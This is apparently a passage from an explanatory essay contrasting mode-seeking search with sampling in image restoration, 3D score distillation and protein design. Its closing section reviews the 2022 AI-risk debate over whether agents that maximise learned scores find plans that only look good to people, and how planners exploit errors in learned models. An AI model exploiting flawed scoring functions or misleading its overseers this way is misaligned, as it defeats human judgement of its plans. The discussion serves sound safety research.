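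Measuring how close a restoration comes to the mode requires its posterior density. In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) extended dual score matching to estimate this density. They treat damage as noise whose strength varies across the image, so a missing pixel is one with a huge amount of noise. Their network estimates the density of images under many patterns of noise, which gives both p(x) and p(y) in Bayes' rule.

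They took one photograph with a missing region and compared the prior and posterior densities of restorations from three methods. DPS is a widely used approximate posterior sampler, RED-Diff approximates a search for the mode, and the third method samples with the new network. RED-Diff's restorations were smooth and had a high prior density, while those of DPS had a low one. Both methods' restorations had a low posterior density. The new sampler's restorations had prior densities close to that of the original photograph and posterior densities only slightly lower.

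So the method that behaved most like a search for the mode ended up far from it. Its images had a high prior density, so by Bayes' rule their likelihood must have been low, meaning that they matched the visible pixels too loosely. The mismatch may be invisible. The noise in the main inpainting test had a standard deviation of only 0.0001, so an error of 0.0003 in one pixel, less than a tenth of a brightness level, lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats. The same error in all 2,071 visible pixels of a small face image lowers it by more than 9,000 nats. The ratings are also somewhat biased towards the new sampler, because the same network generated its images and rated them.

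PSNR and FID do not depend on that network's densities. RED-Diff had the best PSNR and the worst FID in all four combinations of task and dataset that Zilberstein and colleagues report for these three methods. In filling in missing regions of faces, it had a PSNR of 17.96 and an FID of 47.8, compared with 17.70 and 34.6 for the new sampler.

### Where approximate posterior samplers fail

Most posterior samplers do not sample from the posterior exactly either. At each noise level they need the gradient of log p(y | x_t), where

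p(y | x_t) = average of p(y | x₀) over all clean images x₀ that could lie behind x_t

Calculating this average would take far too much computation, so DPS replaces the clean images with their mean. Other methods replace them with a Gaussian distribution around the mean.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, study the consequences on small artificial problems. They represent the prior by a finite set of examples. The exact posterior is then the same examples weighted by their likelihoods, and adding noise turns it into a mixture of Gaussians that they can calculate at any noise level. They can therefore see where a sampler first goes wrong and how wrong its final output is.

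Even with the exact score of the prior, a linear measurement and a posterior with only one peak, the Gaussian methods sometimes produced samples from other peaks of the prior, which the measurement had ruled out. Burns and Fridovich-Keil trace this to an overestimate of the posterior's spread partway through sampling. Some samples drift so far from the correct region that the prior determines the rest of their path, as if there were no measurement. DPS had the wrong spread at every noise level. With nonlinear measurements, it missed some peaks of the posterior, added false ones and gave real ones the wrong weights. Adjusting its main setting helped only in some cases.

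Such errors could be dangerous in medicine. Burns and Fridovich-Keil point out that a sampler might reconstruct a healthy-looking image from the MRI scan of a patient with a tumour, and that a doctor could not easily check the image against the raw measurements. A better diffusion model would not remove the error, because the prior does not cause it.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil's results also limit what one can conclude from the comparisons between DAPS and the MAP methods. They did not test DAPS, but it also relies on approximations to sample from the posterior, and the MAP methods search incompletely for the mode. So when a MAP method does better than DAPS, this does not show that the true mode is better than a true posterior sample.

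### Score distillation in DreamFusion

Large collections of 3D objects for training are scarce, so *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a text-to-image diffusion model to create 3D objects. It represents each object by a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and opacity of every point in space. A renderer can then produce an image of the object from any angle. The task is to find settings θ of this network whose renderings all have high density under the diffusion model.

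They first tried to minimise the diffusion model's own training loss for the rendered image, as a way of finding a mode. They knew that modes can be far from typical samples, but hoped that using many noise levels would avoid the problem. It did not produce realistic results, even for ordinary flat images. Leaving out one expensive and unstable factor of the gradient worked much better. The resulting method, score distillation sampling, repeats four steps:

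1. Choose a random camera position and render an image x.
2. Add random noise ε at a random level to obtain z_t.
3. Let the diffusion model predict the noise in z_t, given the text.
4. Change θ in the direction that reduces

   (predicted noise − ε) × ∂x/∂θ

One object takes 15,000 repetitions, or about an hour and a half on four specialised chips.

Despite its name, the method is a search. Poole and colleagues show that it minimises a weighted KL divergence from the noisy versions of the rendering, q, to the model's distribution of noisy images, p:

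KL(q, p) = average over q of [log q(z_t) − log p(z_t)]

For a fixed image, q is always a Gaussian of the same width, so the average of log q(z_t) is constant. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log density of the noisy renderings, with no term in the formula to encourage variety.

The search needed a guidance weight of 100, compared with a typical 7.5 for generating images, because low weights made the objects too smooth. At 100, guidance almost completely determines the update, and it changes the image to increase the ratio p(x | text) / p(x). By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to p(text | x), the probability of the text given the image. The method therefore behaves more like a search for the image that most strongly suggests the text than a search for an image with high probability density.

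The objects were recognisable enough that an image-recognition network picked the right caption from a list for 75.1 per cent of renderings, nearly as often as for real photographs (77.1 per cent). But score distillation often gave oversaturated colours and overly smooth surfaces, and different random starts led to nearly the same object. Poole and colleagues suspect that the lack of variety comes from the form of KL divergence used, which is known to favour modes. The search also found solutions that scored well under the image model but were not proper objects, such as a scene painted on a flat surface. When the prompts did not specify the view, the method produced a bulldog with several faces.

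### A distribution of objects in ProlificDreamer

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *ProlificDreamer*, replaced the single object with a distribution of objects. They minimise the same kind of divergence, but q now covers the renderings of all the objects, so its spread can change and a wider spread lowers the divergence. In the update, a second network's prediction takes the place of the random noise ε:

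predicted noise (diffusion model) − predicted noise (second network)

The second network is a lightly modified copy of the diffusion model that keeps training on renderings of the current objects. The diffusion model's prediction moves the objects towards images that are probable under that model, and the copy's prediction moves them away from what they already look like. If the optimisation converged perfectly, the objects would be samples from the desired distribution. In practice, Wang and colleagues could optimise at most four objects at a time.

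The new method, variational score distillation, works with the ordinary guidance weight of 7.5. Comparing both methods on generating flat images, where θ is the image itself, separates its effect from the complications of 3D. The original method failed with both weak and strong guidance, and at a weight of 100 it again produced oversaturated, overly smooth images. Variational score distillation produced realistic images at 7.5, similar to ordinary samples.

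ProlificDreamer's 3D objects were also far more detailed than DreamFusion's, though part of the gain came from a higher resolution and a better schedule of noise levels. The variational method added no detail when refining the objects' shapes, as opposed to their textures, so the researchers kept the original method for shapes.

### Competing explanations of the oversaturation

Wang and colleagues blame the restriction to a single object, together with the strong guidance, but most of their results came from optimising one object at a time. *SteinDreamer* (2024) makes the difference in quality harder to explain by proving that, for one object, the original and variational methods have the same average update. The random noise and an exact second network's prediction both average to zero, so the choice of which to subtract affects only how much the updates fluctuate. *SteinDreamer* reports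 that the updates fluctuate by clearly different amounts in the two methods, and attributes the difference in quality to this. However, a trained second network is never exact, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its ability to generalise may itself be useful.

*Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* (2024) also centres its explanation on randomness. Drawing fresh noise at every step makes objects blurry at normal guidance weights, and higher weights replace the blur with oversaturation and a lack of detail. The paper proposes computing the noise by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the current image, which made the results much sharper. Mode-seeking could still be a cause, because this change also brings the optimisation closer to the path an ordinary sampler would follow. *Diverse Score Distillation* (2024) similarly argues that the original update corresponds to the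 gradient of the log-likelihood but not to any sampler's path.

There is more agreement that strong guidance causes the oversaturation. *VividDreamer* (2024) tested each part of the update separately by optimising flat images. The guidance part alone caused serious oversaturation and distortion, even when the starting image was of high quality. The remaining part alone turned the same image into noise, which helps to explain why the method needs guidance. *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* (2024) likewise attributes both the oversaturation and the smoothing to the guidance part. That part points from images in general towards images that fit the text, but the image being optimised is not a typical image to begin with. *AnchorDS* (2025) makes a similar criticism and proposes a starting point that changes with the object.

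*Adversarial Score Distillation* (2023) found that the content of the variational method's images fluctuated during optimisation when guidance was weak. *Target-Balanced Score Distillation* (2025) compared 2D images generated for everyday captions, and the original method's images were again oversaturated and too smooth. The images from the variational method and the "bridge" paper's method came closest to real ones, but the variational method's images were blurry all over.

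## Protein sequences tested in the laboratory

Measures of image quality such as FID depend on trained networks, which have their own errors. Protein design has a stricter test, because a laboratory can make a designed protein and measure whether it folds and works. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and most chains must fold into a particular shape to function. Because sequences are discrete, the most probable one doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, so a bad mode must be either atypical or a result of approximation error.

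### Consensus design

Related proteins from different species usually have similar shapes, but their sequences may differ at most of their positions. Biologists compare the sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one protein per row and corresponding positions in the same column. Consensus design builds a protein from the most common amino acid in each column.

The consensus sequence is the most probable sequence under a model that treats every position as independent, but it is very atypical of that model's samples. Suppose a protein has 57 positions and the most common amino acid at each has a frequency of 40 per cent. A sequence sampled from the model then matches the consensus at about 23 positions on average, and matches it at all 57 only about twice in 10²³ draws.

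Sternke, Tripp and Barrick (2025), in *Protein stability is determined by single-site bias rather than pairwise covariance*, made proteins of this kind and compared them with the modes of a richer model. The Potts model also takes account of which amino acids tend to occur together:

log p(a₁, …, a_L) = sum of hᵢ(aᵢ) + sum of Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) − log Z

Here aᵢ is the amino acid at position i, the h terms describe single positions, the J terms describe pairs, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The researchers fitted the model to 19,221 homeodomains, small proteins that bind to DNA and help control genes. They then ran three sets of 1,000 searches. The first set looked for highly probable sequences, the second maximised only the h terms, and the third used the independent model, whose most probable sequence was the consensus.

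The table gives the average energy needed to unfold the proteins (higher means more stable) and the concentration at which one protein of each kind binds DNA (lower means tighter binding).

| Sequences | Stability (kcal/mol) | DNA binding (nM) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.9 | 787 |
| Independent model | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Potts model, all terms | 8.2 | 343 |
| Potts model, h terms only | 14.0 | 8.9 |

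At room temperature, each additional 1.4 kcal/mol of folding stability multiplies the ratio of folded to unfolded molecules by ten. A typical natural homeodomain has about 700 folded molecules for each unfolded one, and a protein from the independent model has about 50 million.

The Potts searches with all terms ended in two clusters of similar sequences, and the figure of 8.2 comes from one of them. In the other cluster, three of the four proteins tested dissolved too poorly to be measured, even though their sequences were highly probable. The most stable proteins came from the search that ignored the J terms, although the full Potts model, the better of the two, gives them a lower probability than the sequences found with all terms.

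Consensus design has been less clearly successful at preserving enzyme activity. Sternke and colleagues repeated the exercise with adenylate kinase, an enzyme of 214 amino acids. The consensus enzyme was very stable but converted only about one molecule per second. The two enzymes from the Potts model converted 68 and 244, both within the natural range, though the paper is inconsistent about which was faster. The researchers tested only one enzyme of each kind, so the results cannot show which terms matter for activity, but they note that consensus enzymes often seem to be less efficient than natural ones.

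One possible reason is that choosing the most common amino acid at each position separately can combine amino acids that never occur together. Suppose 40 per cent of the proteins in a family have K at one position and E at another, 30 per cent have R and D, and 30 per cent have L and D. The most common amino acid is K at the first position and D at the second, but no protein in the family has both.

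### Why a mode can make a good protein

Natural selection keeps a protein stable enough to work but only weakly favours extra stability, so natural proteins can carry many slightly harmful mutations. Related proteins tend to carry different ones, so each mutation is rare in its column of the alignment and is left out of the consensus. *Consensus designs and thermal stability determinants of a human glutamate transporter* gives this explanation for the stability of its redesigned membrane protein. If a natural protein has ten such mutations and each lowers its stability by 0.6 kcal/mol, removing them all adds 6 kcal/mol, close to the average gain for the homeodomains.

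Each fault is rare, so the mode avoids them all, but there are so many chances for a fault that nearly every sample has at least one, as with the spelling errors in the earlier example of 100-word stories. The searches also kept the protein's length fixed, which rules out the very short outputs that are often the mode in machine translation.

Consensus proteins tend to keep their function because the amino acids that a protein needs for its task are usually the same throughout the family, as Langlois, Tripp and Barrick point out in the review *Protein engineering*. Serpins, for example, are proteins that block certain enzymes. *Probing the folding pathway of a consensus serpin using single tryptophan mutants* reports that a consensus serpin could still do this and was far more stable than its natural relatives. In *The Architecture of the Anbu Complex Reflects an Evolutionary Intermediate*,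 researchers could not obtain a bacterial protein from several more species in soluble, folded form, but the consensus version was highly soluble and did not unfold until 80 °C.

These proteins are useful because their designers want a stable protein and don't need a typical member of the family. The consensus would be a very misleading guide to how stable natural homeodomains are.

Sampling from the same column frequencies has worked much worse. Sternke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on WW domains, a family of small proteins, in which none of the 43 sequences that preserved only the single-position frequencies folded. When the designs also preserved correlations between positions, 12 of 43 folded. A rare amino acid may be harmless in a natural protein because another part of the protein compensates for it. Sampling each position independently introduces such amino acids without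 the compensating part, while the consensus mostly avoids them. The consensus successes and the sampling failures come from different protein families, so the comparison is not controlled, but the contrast is large.

### Temperature experiments on enzymes

Russ, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known laboratory test of sampling from a Potts model, reported in *An evolution-based model for designing chorismate mutase enzymes*. Bacteria need chorismate mutase to make two amino acids. The researchers took bacteria that lacked the enzyme, gave each cell the gene for one natural or designed version, and grew them all together without those amino acids. Cells with a working enzyme multiplied, and the researchers identified the versions these cells carried by sequencing DNA before and after growth.

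About 38 per cent of 1,130 natural enzymes worked in this test, which provides a standard for judging the designs. The others come from different organisms, and some probably carry out a related reaction, so failing the test doesn't mean they are defective.

Russ and colleagues sampled sequences at temperatures of 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and tested between 493 and 615 at each. The temperature applies to the probability of the whole sequence, as in Karan and Du's method for text, so T = 0.33 means sampling from roughly p³. At both lower temperatures, the designs worked about as often as the natural enzymes or slightly more often. At a temperature of 1, they did poorly. Across all three temperatures, 481 of 1,618 designs (about 30 per cent) worked. None of the 326 sequences that preserved only the single-position frequencies worked.

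Forty-six of the working designs differed from their closest natural relative in more than 35 per cent of their amino acids. Five designs that the researchers purified were roughly as efficient as natural enzymes, although two of them were less efficient than any natural enzyme the researchers listed.

Of the designs that the model gave a probability in the natural range, 45 per cent worked, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of those below it. Many samples at a temperature of 1 fell below this range. Russ and colleagues attribute this partly to regularisation, a penalty in training that keeps the h and J terms small when data are scarce.

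A lower temperature can correct this. For example, if regularisation shrinks every h and J to two thirds of its true value, the learned distribution is flatter than the true one. Sampling at T = 2/3 divides every term by 2/3 and restores the true distribution exactly, so it favours the mode no more than evolution does. Sampling at T = 1/3 would draw from the square of the true distribution, renormalised.

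In practice, regularisation does not shrink all terms equally, so lowering the temperature corrects for this only imperfectly. *Generative power of a protein language model trained on multiple sequence alignments* (2022) reports that lowering the temperature of Potts models greatly improved the sequences' average score under the model and somewhat improved measures of their predicted structure. But the sequences became less diverse, and their frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs matched those of natural proteins much less well.

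In *Exploring the space of self-reproducing ribozymes using generative models*, Lambert, Opuu and colleagues (2025) compared designs with the same number of mutations to control for the possibility that low temperatures succeed only by producing sequences closer to natural ones. They trained a Potts model on 815 relatives of a natural 197-nucleotide ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme.

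Half of the variants made by random mutation were still active at 5 mutations from the original. For variants from the Potts model, the equivalent distance was 20 mutations at temperature 1 and 45 at temperature 0.3. The threshold for counting as active was low, at 0.17 per cent of the original's activity. Still, lowering the temperature clearly helped the model produce mutations that were compatible with each other.

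The drawback is lower diversity. *Expanding functional protein sequence space using high entropy generative models* (Netti, Hinds and colleagues, 2026) compared four Potts models of chorismate mutase that matched the natural pair correlations about equally well but had entropies ranging from 113 to 150 nats. The effective number of sequences a model can generate is e to the power of its entropy in nats, so the broadest model covered about 10¹⁶ times as many sequences as the narrowest.

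| Difference from closest natural enzyme | Narrowest model, share working | Broadest model, share working |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% | 31.8% | 30.9% |
| 40–45% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| 60–65% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Close to natural enzymes, the broad model's more diverse designs worked almost as often as the narrow model's. Further away, the narrow model succeeded more often, but the difference is uncertain because the last row contains only a handful of working enzymes. A laboratory that needs one working enzyme and can test only a few designs may prefer the narrow model. The broad model is much better for estimating how many working enzymes could exist, because a success rate two or five times lower is a small difference compared with a factor of 10¹⁶ in diversity.

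Theory also supports adjusting the temperature after training. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model whose behaviour they could calculate. They found that when one such model learns from data generated by another, sampling at a temperature other than 1 can bring its outputs closer to those of the original model. They say the trade-off between function and diversity in real sequence models is still poorly understood.

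### Optimising against a structure predictor

Another approach is to search for a sequence that maximises the confidence of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence and estimates how reliable the prediction is. AlphaFold2 then serves as a scoring function rather than a density over sequences, because its confidence does not measure how common a sequence is, the scores of all sequences do not add up to one, and the network was not trained to generate sequences.

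Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this approach to design proteins in which several identical chains join into a ring. They started from a random sequence and made random changes to it, guided by a score that combined AlphaFold2's confidence with the symmetry of the predicted structure. Within a few hundred steps, the search usually settled on a sequence with a confidently predicted, symmetric shape.

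They tried to produce 150 of these sequences in bacteria. Almost none gave a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. A few were slightly soluble, but none passed both tests of whether the chains had folded and joined as intended.

Wicky and colleagues suspect that the search had found "adversarial" sequences, which score well because of errors in the network. This would be the selection of errors described earlier, with AlphaFold2's score in place of a log-density. Another possibility is that AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes correctly but its score left out other properties that a soluble protein needs. RoseTTAFold2, a separately trained structure predictor, did not confidently predict the intended shapes for most of the sequences, which favours the first explanation. Both problems could also have occurred.

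### Redesign with ProteinMPNN

The shapes themselves turned out to be good. Wicky and colleagues kept them and replaced the sequences with new ones generated by ProteinMPNN, an autoregressive model trained on experimentally determined structures of natural and other proteins. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) introduced the model. Given the shape of a protein's backbone, ProteinMPNN defines a probability distribution over amino acid sequences, from which one can sample.

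For each shape, the researchers generated 24 to 48 sequences and used AlphaFold2 only to check them. Of 96 new designs, 71 gave high yields of soluble protein, with a median of 247 milligrams per litre. Dauparas and colleagues count 73 soluble designs in the same set. Fifty had the expected size, and a stricter test confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The crystal structures of seven designs closely matched the intended shapes. RoseTTAFold2 also predicted that almost all of the new sequences would fold as intended.

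Other differences confound this comparison between searching and sampling. The new sequences came from a different model, which had learned from real proteins which kinds of sequence suit a given shape. The researchers also used only some of the original shapes and kept only designs that passed AlphaFold2's check. However, choosing among a few dozen sequences gives much less opportunity to exploit errors than hundreds of steps of optimisation. A more informative test would be to make ProteinMPNN's most probable sequence for each shape and compare it with samples at several temperatures.

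Dauparas and colleagues compared temperatures by computer and found that raising the temperature made the sequences considerably more diverse and only slightly reduced how often they matched the natural amino acid. In *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025), temperatures below 1 brought ProteinMPNN's distribution closer to that of real sequences. As with the Potts models, a lower temperature seems to correct some approximation error. Neither comparison shows which temperature gives the most working proteins.

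ProteinMPNN also improved on Rosetta, an older program that searches for the sequence with the lowest energy according to a physical model. For one set of ring-shaped proteins, 88 per cent of the ProteinMPNN designs were soluble and about 28 per cent had the right number of chains, compared with 40 per cent and none of the Rosetta designs. For a set of larger, cage-like assemblies, the two programs had similar overall success rates, but the Rosetta designs had needed more than a week of manual correction.

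Later enzyme projects had mixed results. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, bacteria produced no detectable amount of the original optimised protein or of two sequences from a first round of redesign with ProteinMPNN. Six of eight sequences from later rounds gave detectable protein, and two of these yielded about 500 milligrams per litre. In *Replicating PET Hydrolytic Activity by Positioning Active Sites*, bacteria produced little protein from the designs for a plastic-degrading enzyme. Redesign significantly improved the yield of one design, but only to about 2.5 milligrams per litre.

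### Likelihood in protein language models

Protein language models learn from millions of sequences from many families, much as language models learn from text. The likelihoods they assign often help predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. However, a very high likelihood can be a sign that a sequence is repetitive.

Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, found that many of the natural protein segments that the model ESM2 rated most likely consisted of repeated patterns. ESM2 is trained to fill in hidden amino acids, so they hid each position in turn, recorded the probability of the correct amino acid given all the others, and combined the results into a pseudo-perplexity. A value of 1 means that every correct amino acid received a probability of 1.

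When the researchers joined a protein segment to a copy of itself, the pseudo-perplexity fell to about 1. The same happened with random amino acid sequences, which are not expected to fold or function. The model was predicting each hidden amino acid from the matching position in the other copy. When the researchers hid that position too, the model's predictions became uncertain again. When they put a clearly unsuitable amino acid there instead, the model usually predicted that amino acid.

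ESM2's pseudo-likelihood, the product of these probabilities, is a scoring function and not a density. There are about 10¹³⁰ ways to choose 100 random amino acids and then repeat them. If each of these sequences has a pseudo-likelihood close to one, the sum is far greater than one, but the probabilities of different sequences can't add up to more than one. A natural protein of the same length with a pseudo-perplexity of 5 would score about 320 nats lower, so an unrestricted search for the highest score would probably find a repetitive sequence.

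An autoregressive model is partly protected from this effect, because it must predict the first copy without access to the second. In ProGen2, which is autoregressive, doubling a sequence lowered the perplexity considerably but not to 1. The effect also depends on the network's design. The predictions of CARP, which mainly compares nearby positions, became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids. Those of LC-PLM, which has a different design, never became completely certain, even with 32 copies of a short unit.

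Kantroo and colleagues did not make any of these proteins. Their experiments show that high likelihood can be unrelated to function, but not that every repetitive protein is nonfunctional, and some natural proteins with repeated patterns work well. Repetition is also a practical concern when generating proteins. *Pretrained protein language models choose between sequence novelty and structural completeness* reports that the recommended settings for ProtGPT2 combine a temperature of 1 with a penalty on repetition. The review *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering* states more generally that protein language models often give high confidence to sequences that do not fold in experiments, but it does not give a rate.

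There is less evidence about how best to sample from these models. *Protein language model-generated enzyme sequences exhibit high stability in molecular dynamics simulations* compared two thresholds for discarding improbable choices when generating chorismate mutases. With the stricter threshold of 0.5, 48 of 54 structures resembled a particular natural enzyme, compared with 21 of 91 at 0.75. Among the simulated structures that resembled it, 10 of 16 were very stable at 0.5 and 18 of 21 at 0.75. Stricter sampling produced a larger share of structures with a known shape but did not make the proteins more stable, though the numbers are small and the researchers judged stability only by simulation. The laboratory evidence that lower temperatures help comes from Potts models of single families, and it may not apply to language models trained on many families.

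## The most face-like image and the planning of actions

When researchers searched for protein sequences that AlphaFold2 rated highly, almost none of the sequences they found produced soluble protein. A 2022 debate about the risks of advanced AI centred on whether any system that searches for what a learned function rates highest would fail in a similar way. It started with pictures of faces and moved on to plans of action, and there is now some experimental evidence about plans.

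### Faces without noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic for humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that leaving a single element out of a description of human values could ruin the future it describes. If the description left out boredom, for example, the best possible future under it might be one perfect moment repeated for ever.

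Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like one. Yet image generators do not leave out noses. Almost none of the generated faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com had an unusual shape, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who lists human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors, and Grace doubts that small errors in values would be disastrous.

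Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied by asking what the "faciest possible thing" would look like. Commenters disagreed about what the phrase meant, partly because there are several ways to get an image out of networks that have learned about faces.

### Three operations

The website used StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two parts. The generator G turns a vector z of Gaussian noise into an image G(z), and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The space of possible noise vectors is called the latent space.

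| Operation | Output | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | G(z) for a random z | An ordinary face, very rarely a broken one |
| Taking the densest noise vector | G(0) | An ordinary face in one test |
| Maximising a face rating | The image that a classifier or discriminator rates highest | Often nothing like a face |

Grace's evidence comes from sampling. One commenter thought Soares meant the second operation. This commenter set the noise vector of a StyleGAN2 model to zero, where a Gaussian has its highest density, and got a normal face. Others thought Soares meant the third operation.

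### The densest noise vector

The zero vector is the mode of the noise, but the normal face it produces may not be the mode of the images, because the generator lowers density wherever it stretches volume. The normal face is therefore consistent with the blank and cartoon-like images found in searches of diffusion models.

StyleGAN2's noise vectors have 512 numbers, so the density at zero is about e²⁵⁶ times higher than at a typical random vector. Now suppose that around some typical vector the generator stretches each of the 512 directions only half as much as it does around zero. That raises the image's density by a factor of 2⁵¹², or about e³⁵⁵, which more than makes up for the difference. The image from the typical vector is then e⁹⁹ times denser than the image from the zero vector. If the generator stretches least around plain images, which have little detail to vary, its densest image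 will be much plainer than G(0). (Strictly, a GAN's images lie on a 512-dimensional surface within the much larger space of pixels, so this is density per unit of surface.)

StyleGAN2 further complicates the test by rescaling every noise vector to a fixed length before using it. After rescaling, all directions are equally probable, so the distribution has no mode. The zero vector has no direction, so the generator never receives it in training. The result was still a face, which is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about which images are most probable under the model.

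The commenter expected diffusion models to behave the same way but showed only the StyleGAN2 result. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because shortening the noise vector in the experiments described earlier removed detail.

### Maximising a face rating

A classifier estimates the probability that an image shows a face. Like AlphaFold2's confidence, this is a scoring function and not a density. By Bayes' rule, an exact classifier would satisfy

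log [P(face | x) / P(no face | x)] = log p(x | face) − log p(x | no face) + constant

An image that almost never occurs can therefore get a very high rating if it is much rarer among other images than among faces. Suppose that half of all images are faces, and that a feature x is normally distributed with a mean of 1 in faces and 0 in other images, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The right-hand side is then x − ½, which has no maximum. A value of 10 gets a rating of 99.99 per cent, although only about one face in 10¹⁹ has a value that high. Even a perfect classifier can therefore give its highest ratings to images unlike any real face.

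Learned classifiers also make errors that a search can exploit. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, became known for hallucination-like pictures, which it made by repeatedly changing images to strengthen the patterns that a classifier network detected in them. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which takes up Grace's example, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how rare such errors can be. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But its boundary between the spheres was wrong in most directions, so a search can find points on each sphere that the network would assign to the other, even though random testing found none.

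It is less clear whether these errors are unavoidable. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by today's methods would keep errors that a powerful search could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that a large enough network could probably learn to avoid them through adversarial training, which trains it on images altered to mislead it.

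Later results give Christiano's view some support. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers in this way and then searched for small changes to a photograph that would change the classifier's answer. They limited the changes to a size of 30, on a scale where two photographs are typically about 130 apart. People who saw the altered images briefly also tended to change their answers, while random changes of the same size had no effect. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a sign that the problem may be solvable. However, the search had to stay close to a real photograph, which makes it a much easier test than an unrestricted search for the most face-like image. A reader of the essay also objects that adversarial training needs a definition of the permitted changes and a correct label for each altered example, and it is hard to see where either would come from when the task is to judge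 possible futures.

### Selecting outcomes or sampling plans

Realistic samples do support Grace's narrower claim that a network can learn a complicated concept without leaving out an important part. The disagreement is over whether an AI system that acts in the world could use that knowledge safely.

Those who defended Soares's question argued that an agent needs to do more than imitate. Writing an extremely good essay requires recognising which essays are better than the rest, as well as being able to produce many typical ones. One of them remarked that the most probable essay would be no help. Unlike a face generator, an agent that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes searches for outcomes that its scoring function rates highly, so the function must remain accurate for whatever the search finds.

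The defenders had two more reasons for thinking faces too easy a comparison. First, people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, because they only have to look at it. It is harder for them to judge whether a plan will turn out well, and a search might find plans that only appear good to them. Second, one ruined face in a million is tolerable on a website, but one disastrous action in a million may be too many, and good average performance does not rule it out.

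The opposing view is that an agent need not search in this way at all. A classifier alone can't produce a good picture, because it has learned the boundaries between categories and not what makes a picture realistic. Text-to-image systems combine a generative model with information about what the user wants, and so sample from realistic images that fit the request. An agent could do the same with plans:

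p(plan | success) ∝ p(plan) × P(success | plan)

The first factor comes from a generative model of plans and the second from a scoring function. On this view, an unrealistic plan is the equivalent of a grotesque face, and would simply fail. A realistic plan with a bad outcome is more dangerous. It is like a convincing picture of a skeleton when the user asked for a happy person. The proposed remedy is to improve the scoring function along with the generator.

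How much protection this offers depends on how rare success is. Suppose that a share c of the generator's plans are bad and that the scoring function accepts a share s of all plans. Even if it accepts every bad plan, the bad share among accepted plans is at most

c / s

If one plan in a million is bad and the function accepts one in 100, at most one accepted plan in 10,000 is bad. But if the function accepts only one plan in a million, every accepted plan could be bad. Sampling conditioned on success is therefore much safer than searching for the highest rating for ordinary requests, but the difference can disappear when the generator produces successful plans extremely rarely.

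One defender of Soares's question raised a related objection, that staying close to a learned distribution sacrifices quality for typicality. Faces are common in photographs, so a model of photographs generates them easily. The commenter predicted that if a model had learned from every kind of image except faces, guiding it towards faces would give poor or nightmarish results. An agent with an unprecedented task might be in that position. The other side answered that a model can extend its range by continuing to learn from simulations of its own plans.

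### Why planners exploit learned models

Research on robot planning allows a partial test. A conventional planner uses a dynamics model f, which predicts the next state s from the current state and an action a. Trajectory optimisation then looks for the actions with the highest total reward r:

maximise r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T), where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

If f is learned, the search can exploit its errors. Suppose a model of a maze is right about every wall except at one spot, where it predicts that the robot can pass through. A random route will probably miss that spot. But if the shortest route to the goal leads through it, a good optimiser will always choose that route.

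Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) write in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that plans found in this way often look more like adversarial examples than good plans. Practitioners therefore tend to use weak optimisers, such as random shooting, which tries random sequences of actions and keeps the best. As with narrow beams in translation, a less thorough search can give better results because it finds fewer of the model's errors.

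### Sampling whole plans with Diffuser

Janner and colleagues' alternative, Diffuser, is a diffusion model that learns from recorded behaviour and generates complete plans. A plan is a table with one column for each moment, containing the robot's state and its action. Because the model generates all the columns together, a goal at the end can influence the first step. To plan, Diffuser samples from

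p(plan) × h(plan)

rescaled to add up to one, where h favours plans that earn high rewards or reach a goal. The procedure for rewards is:

1. Start with a table of random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise.
3. Shift the plan slightly in the direction that a second network predicts will increase the total reward.
4. Overwrite the first state with the robot's actual state.
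5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, carry out the first action, and plan again.

To plan a route to a goal, the researchers leave out step 3 and fix both the first and last states. The model then fills in the states between them, much as an image model fills in the missing part of a photograph. Step 3 is the same kind of guidance that image models use, and its strength is adjustable. The stronger the guidance, the more the procedure resembles a search for the highest predicted reward.

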